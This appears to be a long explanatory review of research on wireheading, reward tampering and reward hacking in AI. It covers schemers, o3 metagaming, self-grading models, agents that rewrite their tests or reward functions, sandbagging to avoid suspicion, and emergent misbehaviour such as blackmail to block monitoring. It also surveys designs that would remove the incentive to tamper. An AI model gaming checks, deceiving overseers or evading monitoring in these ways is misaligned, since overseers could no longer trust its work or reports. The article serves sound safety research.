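A system might also tamper with its reward by accident. The participant in the forum debate mentions a stray cosmic ray that flips a bit of the stored reward, or an AI that changes its memory out of curiosity. The resulting reward would strengthen whatever the AI had been doing or thinking. Turner proposes keeping the reward button out of reach until the system can understand what pressing it would do. This is practical for a physical button, but much harder when a language model learns to program on the same computer that runs its tests. Such a model can also find the grader without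 an accident, because it already has a concept of graders and can search for one.

### Three systems with the same score

Suppose three cleaning robots have all finished training with perfect marks from the *grader*, the person or program that scores their work. The first wants clean floors, and the second wants reward. The third wants something unrelated, and cleans only because robots that score badly get retrained or scrapped. Researchers call a system like the third a *schemer*.

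| Situation | Wants clean floors | Wants reward | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader marks accurately | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
| The robot learns that the grader prefers shine to cleanliness | Cleans | Polishes | Polishes, as long as marks affect its future |
| The robot is sure that nobody will mark the work | Cleans | Hard to predict | Pursues its own goal |
| Developers truthfully offer full marks for wrecking a test room, and will retrain any robot that accepts | Declines | Accepts | Declines, to avoid retraining |

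Changing what the robot believes about the grader distinguishes the first robot from the other two, but not those two from each other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) accepts this limit and counts both as reward-seeking. The offer in the last row, which researchers call an "honest test", could identify the robot that wants reward, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that an AI may not believe the offer. If developers trained away every system that accepted, the next one might learn to distrust such offers, or it might want to stay in use and hide its motives more carefully.

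Flawed marking also leads training to select against the robot that wants clean floors. If sweeping dirt under the rug earns a point, that robot scores lower than the other two. Redwood Research sees a reason to expect the robot that wants reward rather than the schemer. The schemer must reason that good marks will serve its real goal, and since that extra step never changes what it does in training, the step may disappear. On the other hand, a great many long-term goals would give a system reason to scheme. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post objects that counting possible goals shows little unless we know which ones a network tends to learn.

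In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders considers systems that want reward for the current episode the most likely kind. An episode is a stretch of activity whose actions share a reward, so such a system would not care about reward in later tasks. It would have much less reason than Cohen's agent to build lasting defences.

Real systems may have a mix of motivations. One might want to help in conversation and want marks when it writes code. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a "wireheader", which cares about internal states that accompanied success in training, much as people care about happiness. It would usually behave like the robot that wants reward, but would also accept a machine that gave it those internal states without success.

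### What models write about their graders

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers can search this text for mentions of graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, did this for OpenAI's model o3 over part of the reinforcement learning that improved its skills, before any safety training. In the study, "metagaming" means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents.

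Metagaming increased during training, both in safety tests and in difficult engineering tasks. Remarks that a task looked like a safety test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in the safety tests and never appeared in the engineering tasks. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't simply due to the model writing more.

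The model's behaviour did not always change with its reasoning. In another test, the model privately filled in a survey about upgrades it might receive, then had to give a safety board a copy, which it could falsify. Over training, it wrote more about what the test might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reasons for those actions can't be read directly from the model's written reasoning. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show metagaming at all.

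Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 per cent in the late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in this training) to 58.3 per cent in the released model. In the log test, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The released model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about graders while still taking them into account. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* also found lower scores for the released o3 than for the late checkpoint. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in ordinary use in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

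When a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do this", it shows that it has the idea of reward and connects it with the task, but this doesn't prove that it wants reward. Turner notes that the model may instead be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AIs talk in the training text, or seeking reward as a means to some other end. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models whose training rewarded misbehaviour, therefore records separately whether a model mentions a grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply. Even a stated reason may not have produced the action, so to test it, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the action changes.

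A model's silence about graders is also poor evidence that it isn't pursuing reward. In tests of reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. A model that sides with users may still be pursuing reward. One did so against a grader's stated preference because, it wrote, graders would reward that.

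### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. The preferences had to conflict because when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please users.

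Let $R_1$ be how often a model behaves in a certain way when it believes that the grader favours this and the other party opposes it, and $R_2$ how often it does so when it believes the reverse. The measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right party, but in three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

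The team then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so better absorption of all the documents doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks.

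In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the late checkpoint had learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, while a copy taught the opposite broke it 9 per cent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The odds of a broken promise were nearly 70 times as high under the first set of beliefs as under the second for the late checkpoint, but only about twice as high for the early one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any invented documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

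Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred code style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results are stronger evidence than any transcript because the researchers changed what the models believed and found that their behaviour changed too. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences. However, the results come from o3 checkpoints without safety training, mostly on programming tasks, and the documents made the preferences unusually prominent.

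Evidence about more recent models comes largely from their developers' system cards, which Højmark and colleagues review. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that early snapshots speculated about what a grader might check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it to score. The Claude Mythos card describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This explanation shows that the model considered how its work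 would look to a checker, but not whether it wanted the score for its own sake.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current models increasingly misbehave as if they wanted to score well, though their misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent. A commenter on Turner's 2025 post similarly says that o3 seems to want to "solve the task", where the task is closer to whatever earns reward than to what the user meant. The commenter adds that o3 probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could.

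Turner has said what would disprove the prediction about ordinary training. Given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, a system would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied settings. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, without developers having trained it to maximise reward. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise 87 per cent of the time doesn't meet this standard, because it broke the promise to finish the task and didn't interfere with the reward signal.

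## Experiments on agents that can reach their own reward

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. Other researchers have given an agent some control over its own reward, trained it, and checked whether it still did the task.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting ran the most direct test. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

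The reward came in three versions. In the "Control" version, an outside measure of the answer's quality set the reward. In the "Honest" version, the model also gave its answer a grade from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "Selfgrade" version, the grade was the reward. The last two versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade set the reward, not from the act of grading.

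Africa and Ting first prove that a reward maximiser in this position should cheat. Suppose an honest attempt earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Giving itself top marks earns the agent 1 at every step, a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it is honest for one step and then does as well as possible, it gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

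This holds for any discount factor, because tampering here takes no time and carries no risk, so even the most impatient agent gains from it. A short-sighted robot that had to stop work for ten steps to tamper would keep cleaning. The proof assumes most of what it concludes, since it starts from an action that always gives the maximum reward. It also doesn't imply that the model will neglect the task, only that the reward will stop depending on the answer, since a good answer and nonsense would both get the top grade.

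The models learned to give themselves high grades. When Llama wrote summaries under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews under Selfgrade.

Control over the reward accounts for only part of the 0.92 inflation on summaries. Under Honest, where the model gained nothing by inflating the grade, inflation was still about 0.55. The difference, about 0.37, is a better estimate of the effect. Some of the inflation under Honest may come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which counts how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly, so a model that grades it highly isn't necessarily overrating it. On arithmetic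 and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation under Honest was close to zero or negative.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage cheating because the model expects less from honest work. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that no grade can exceed 1. A model that gets 80 per cent of its reviews right therefore cannot inflate its grades by more than 0.2 on average, however much it cheats. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right under Selfgrade while inflating its grades, which is consistent with its reward no longer depending on its answers.

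Every prompt asked for a grade, so these models didn't have to discover anything. Training only had to make high numbers more likely, which it can do even if the model has no concept of reward. Africa and Ting expect that separating the grade from the reward will work less well on more capable models, because those models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to persuade people to deploy them.

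Developers also use rewards that a model produces less directly. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns reward if it matches the most common one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of this training on science questions, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 0 to two unrelated problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it got full reward. Such rewards can sometimes replace checked answers, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) sets out to explain when, but it also lists several studies in which this kind of training collapsed or a mistaken consensus displaced the right answer.

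### A satisfaction signal with a reset button

A model that grades its own work can give itself full marks indefinitely. If the available reward were limited to a small fixed amount, cheating might not be worth the effort. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this idea with a reward modelled on hunger.

The agent moves around a small grid, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays nearly 1 if the agent is quick, but the payment shrinks with every step and is only 0.1 at the time limit. Because a beginner rarely gets that far, the agent also has three needs that reward it along the way: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number $h$ between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive is

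$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Each step pays the fall in the drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. When we add up an episode of $T$ steps, everything in the middle cancels:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

The agent can never collect more relief than the drive it started with, even if future rewards are discounted. If it lets its needs grow, it loses reward, and relieving them later only returns what it lost.

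Metoyer then added a button, an action that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step gives the full reward of 0.75, and later presses give almost nothing. If needs grow by 1/160 a step, for example, the drive climbs to only 0.03 after 16 steps, so pressing again then gives a reward of 0.03. The goal is still worth about 0.98 to an agent that reaches it in 17 steps, the typical length of the shortest route. The best plan is therefore to press the button once or twice and then solve the task. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, at the growth rates used with the button, the best such plan had a discounted return of at least 1.46, while no plan that misses the goal can have a return above 0.75.

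The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs ended with an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 2 of 80 with the button. In a second task, fetching a ball from a locked room, the button reduced successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none.

The agents behaved almost at random, unlike Olds's rats, which pressed without pause. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. These agents pressed it on between 6 and 27 per cent, depending mostly on how fast their needs grew. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Even so, their needs stayed low, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward the signal could give.

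Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so its needs never build up and it gets nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything. The agent then learns little from these frequent small rewards except when to press, and they may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this account. Of 77 runs that reached the goal at some point but later failed, only 7 had partly learned how to reach it, so the button seems mostly to have kept the agents from learning the task.

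An analysis of incentives would have missed this failure. Cohen and colleagues ask what a capable planner would do, and in this grid such a planner would take its 0.75 and go on to the goal. Limiting the reward removes the incentive to abandon the task, but a learner that is still mostly guessing doesn't choose its actions based on incentives.

The same signal was very useful when the agent couldn't reset it. With only the reward for reaching the goal, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1. Metoyer then penalized the agent for each press.

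| Price per press | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but all 20 solved the task. The total penalty per episode helps explain the jump. At 0.01 per press, the typical agent pressed about 27 times an episode, losing 0.27 for a signal worth up to 0.75. At 0.1, the same number of presses would have lost it 2.7. Agents in seven of the 20 runs at 0.1 still pressed at least once an episode, and the agents learned more slowly than those without a button. Designers can use such a penalty only if they know that the button exists and can detect when the agent presses it.

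Without the button, some agents kept one need low by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This happened in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 a step, and in 18 of 20 when they grew by 1/30. It is the same kind of reward hacking as the racing boat's laps, except that the boat gained reward overall. Metoyer examined agents whose needs grew even faster and found that they were losing reward overall, because the two needs they neglected had risen almost to the maximum.

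Metoyer tested one algorithm on two small tasks, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages an agent to act at random. This could matter a great deal, because the failed agents acted almost at random. The predictions are unusually easy to check, though. Metoyer recorded most of them before training and reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed.

Metoyer compares the button to an earlier experiment with a "noisy TV". Researchers rewarded an agent for encountering things it could not predict, then gave it a television and an action to change the channel. The television is a crude form of hyperporn, in the sense of inputs that an AI makes for itself, because each change of channel surprises the agent without helping it with the task. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task.

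### Gridworlds for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test worlds from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Several of these worlds have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

In one of the worlds, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can tamper with its input by using a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models without training them on the task. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4. The gap was smaller for two other models, and the two rewards were identical for the fourth, a version of Qwen3.

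The larger gaps are consistent with exploiting the observation channel, as Çağatan and Zhao say, but the evidence for exploitation is weak. The prompts told each model which symbol represented it and which way it could move, but not the goal or the reward, so a model might use the bucket just because it was wandering. The best possible observed reward was about 55, so GPT-5-mini was also far from fully exploiting the channel.

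In another world from the same study, a tile marked "I" may switch the agent off, and a safe agent should not avoid it. One version of Qwen3 scored very well, but by accident. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect, and when the tile switched it off, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

An experiment by Osei, summarised by Metoyer, is more informative about tampering because the agent did learn from the reward. The agent worked in a cleaning gridworld with a crude sensor, a setup much like that of the robot with the photograph. It learned to get nearly the maximum reward by gaming the sensor and never achieved the true objective.

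Çağatan and Zhao also trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reward in two worlds other than the tomato world. In both, the reward is faulty but out of the agent's reach. One is a simplified boat race in which the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Before training, all the models had low observed and hidden rewards. After training, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, because they stepped back and forth over one arrow. A different model that completed proper laps without any training on the reward earned 24 in observed reward and 48 in hidden reward. Stepping back and forth earned almost as much observed reward as racing, so once the models had found this strategy, training did little to push them toward another.

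In the other world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to take the shortcut, ending with about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a finer way of assigning credit to each step, but none of these solved the problem. Like Metoyer's agents, the models settled on the first reliable source of reward they found, though here the exploit did increase their reward.

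### Rewriting the test

In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to game, beginning with flattery, and then gave them access to their own reward function. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), some models rewrote that function without being trained to, in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Neither retraining the models not to game the easier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

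Uuk and colleagues rate this study as weak evidence that reward hacking could contribute to a loss of control. The study showed that such a progression is possible, but the researchers had built every stage. The reviewers' main doubt is whether models would progress this way under natural conditions.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with most of the help removed. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it earned reward if its program passed a test. It could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Only two of the eight ordinary models trained in this setting learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned reward.

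Khalifa and colleagues then trained the honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying the same reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, but only 1.2 per cent of the solutions contained cheating. After the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B now cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat.

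The examples also affected how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always altered the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never did, and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Whether a model tampers with a reward it can access therefore depends a good deal on what it has already learned, and a developer might not notice if 1.2 per cent of the examples were bad.

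### Misbehaviour that spreads

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in training also began to misbehave in other settings. Its researchers described reward hacks to the models, then trained them in real production coding environments where such hacks were possible. The models that learned the hacks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

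Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to pass. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then tested the models in unrelated scenarios, including ones where a model could frame a colleague or use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Models behaved worse in these scenarios as they learned to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such change.

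The effect depended on how the training presented the cheating. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, the models cheated but scored about as well in the other scenarios as models that had never cheated. So earning reward dishonestly isn't enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. When questioned, the model endorsed this view. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

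Other attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have been less successful. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got open models to hack their rewards consistently. But as a reader pointed out in reply, misbehaviour was rare in every test except the one about framing a colleague, and the margins of error were wide. The study also found no clear benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning hacked their rewards without becoming egregiously misaligned. Reward hacking can clearly lead to wider misbehaviour, but how often it does seems to depend on the model and on training details that nobody has yet identified.

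### Which results are wireheading

These studies use "wireheading", "tampering" and "reward hacking" in different ways. The table sorts their results by whether the agent acted on the process that produces its reward.

| Experiment | What the agent did | Kind of behaviour | How the opportunity arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading, Africa and Ting | Wrote itself high grades | Wireheading | The grade was the reward |
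| Reset button, Metoyer | Cleared the needs that set its reward | Wireheading by input tampering, in nearly random agents | Metoyer added the button |
| Tomatoes, Çağatan and Zhao | Made dry tomatoes look watered | Input tampering, perhaps by accident | The world includes a bucket |
| Boat race and supervisor, Çağatan and Zhao | Stepped back and forth, or took a forbidden shortcut | Reward hacking | The reward is faulty by design |
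| Number puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues | Changed the test or the puzzle | Wireheading by reward-function or input tampering | The model could edit both files |
| Anthropic's 2024 study | Rewrote its reward function | Wireheading by reward-function tampering | Earlier tasks led up to it |

Majority voting is harder to classify. The model that answered 0 to everything did not alter the vote-counting code, which suggests ordinary reward hacking. But its own answers also determined which answer counted as correct, so answering 0 every time made that standard meaningless. This would count as wireheading under Armstrong's definition, which depends on whether an agent has spoiled a narrow measurement. The coding experiments on wider misbehaviour are mixed, since some hacks stopped the tests from checking anything, while others left the tests alone and supplied the expected outputs.

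The self-grading and reset-button experiments give the least evidence about what agents would do without an experimenter's help. In both, tampering was one of the agent's ordinary actions, so the agent could hardly avoid trying it. The researchers in the 2024 study also helped, by rewarding milder forms of cheating first. Khalifa and colleagues came closest to natural conditions, since programming agents often have permission to edit tests. Most of the models they tested left the reward alone until they had seen examples of cheating.

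Developers also create opportunities for reward hacking by mistake. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run during which the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments. Many of the faults were broken tasks, but some environments leaked information about the answers, and one contained reference solutions that the model could read. A model that copies such a solution is reward hacking, not wireheading, because the test still works as its designers intended.

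## Designs meant to remove the incentive

Engineers can fix only the faults they find in a training environment. They can also isolate the reward process from the agent, but Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. They and other researchers have therefore looked for designs that would give an agent no reason to tamper even if it could.

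### Judging a rewrite by the present reward function

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was designing programs that could change any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to have the program score imagined futures with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*.

Suppose the cleaning robot has an hour and two plans. It can clean, which removes five pieces of dirt and earns five points. Or it can rewrite its code so that every image earns 100 points, and collect thousands while the floor stays dirty. An ordinary reward maximiser rewrites the code. The redesigned robot also predicts the images that would follow the rewrite, but it scores them with today's code. Images of an untouched floor earn nothing under that code, so cleaning wins by five points to zero. At time $k$ the robot maximises

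$$\sum_{t>k} R_k(o_t) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R_t(o_t),$$

where $R_k$ is the reward function in place when it makes the plan and $o_t$ is the image at a later time $t$.

An agent that prefers its present reward function may also resist correction. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that starts out rewarded for rocks does not alter the code, but if it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user who would correct it. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent plan as if its present function would govern all its later actions. The prospect of correction then does not affect its plans, so it neither seeks out nor avoids the user.

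Because of that indifference, the agent doesn't prepare for a change of task. It may spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pulling them out, or end up somewhere from which it can't complete the new task. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The argument also depends on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could read the reward function's code, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

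None of this stops input tampering. The robot can earn 50 points under its *present* reward function by holding up the photograph of a dirty floor and taking it away 50 times, because the function's only input is images. For the same reason, the robot could still make hyperporn for itself, meaning images designed to get the highest possible score from that function.

Everitt and colleagues, building on a proposal by Hibbard, suggest giving the reward function the agent's beliefs about the floor instead of the camera image. A robot that has just held up a photograph of a clean floor to its camera still believes that the real floor is dirty. It could try to edit its beliefs, but if it evaluates future situations with its present model of the world, it gains nothing by corrupting that model. The reward function must still read the beliefs correctly, which is difficult because in a neural network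 they are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Any systematic misreading would give the agent a new flaw to exploit.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that assumes there is a true utility function, which measures how good each state of the world is, and uses the reward signal to learn that function. A chess program of this kind would aim to win and would treat a reward of 1 as a sign that it had won.

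Treating reward as evidence is not enough, because an agent can tamper with evidence. Suppose the program can reach either a neutral position or a loss. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, on which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, on which a loss is worth 1. Both hypotheses value the neutral position at 0. An honest loss is worth

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3},$$

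so the program should prefer the neutral position. But it could also lose on purpose and rewire its sensor to report 1. Only the perverse hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for a loss, so the program expects to end up certain that losing is good. It values this plan at 1 and carries it out. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

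Their constraint compares two predictions. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the sensor will report reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ the probability, given the agent's beliefs about utility, that $s$ is really worth $r$. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. With the rewired sensor, the program is certain of seeing a 1 after a loss, but it gives only a 1/3 chance to a loss being worth 1. The two numbers disagree, which rules the plan out. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but merely deciding to look should not, and looking while you hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks that rule.

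Under the constraint, the agent's best plan depends only on the state of the world and its current beliefs about utility, so it has no incentive to fake rewards. The designers don't have to list forbidden actions or work out from the agent's internal state whether it has altered its sensors. In a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent was permitted to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

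The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. The designers also need to make the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate, so they need at least a few situations in which they are sure of its accuracy. It is unknown how well the method works when the beliefs agree only approximately. Another assumption is that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts them, which doesn't hold for the house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower.

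### When any reward might be false

The 2017 paper that introduced the shower robot drops this assumption. Everitt and colleagues take the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states and a true reward function $\dot R$. With the corruption function written as $C_s$, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The measure of performance is *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows everything about its world from the start.

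"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, a robot may divide its time between a kitchen and a hall. In one possible world, time in the kitchen is worth 1 and time in the hall is worth 0, and in another the values are reversed. If corruption makes the observed rewards identical in both worlds, the robot behaves the same way in both, so in one of them it spends at least half its time in the wrong room. Designers therefore have to assume something about where corruption can occur.

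Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are certainly safe, such as the laboratory where the robot was built, and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can move about freely and that high true rewards are common. Even under these assumptions, a reward maximiser can do almost as badly as possible. So can an agent that uses reward only as evidence, because it ends up preferring whichever observed reward seems the best sign of true value, and a corrupt state may display that reward. This result doesn't contradict the 2016 proof, which has stronger assumptions, but it does mean that an agent that treats reward as evidence can still fail if it has too little evidence.

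It helps if the robot can learn about a state from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns how rewarding the shower is only by standing in it, where the sensor is broken. Suppose instead that there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, that the robot can learn about both from either one, and that at most one is corrupt. If the robot learns in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, those values must be right, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. If it had seen only the 0 in the first state and the 1 in the second, it could have ruled out just one of the four possibilities, that the first is worth 1 and the second 0.

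In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, so that accurate reports outnumber corrupt ones. A robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. Stories can also describe the value of places far from the listener. Watching what people do is less reliable, because an action mainly gives information about states the person can reach from where they are. A majority vote corrects only errors that depend on where the robot is, so it doesn't help if the people the robot asks share a prejudice and all give the same wrong answer.

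### Choosing at random among good options

Where cross-checking isn't possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, a method from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. The agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one.

Imagine 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 32 states score above 0.968. An agent that picks one of these at random has roughly a 3 per cent chance of landing on the corrupt one, and otherwise gets at least 0.968, so it can expect about 0.94 per step. The general bound on its average regret, where $|S|$ is the number of states, is

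$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

or about 0.06 in this case.

In a gridworld with 25 tiles, some tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent averaged nearly the same observed reward, 0.915, but a true reward of 0.765. Its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there.

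Random choice does little harm in a grid where several tiles are equally good. It does much more harm when good solutions are rare, as with a difficult proof or a new drug, and the bound then no longer applies. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how an agent could adjust the threshold for itself. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that making the agent more selective can seem to improve its performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilising agent also has no special reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

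### Asking about one action while taking another

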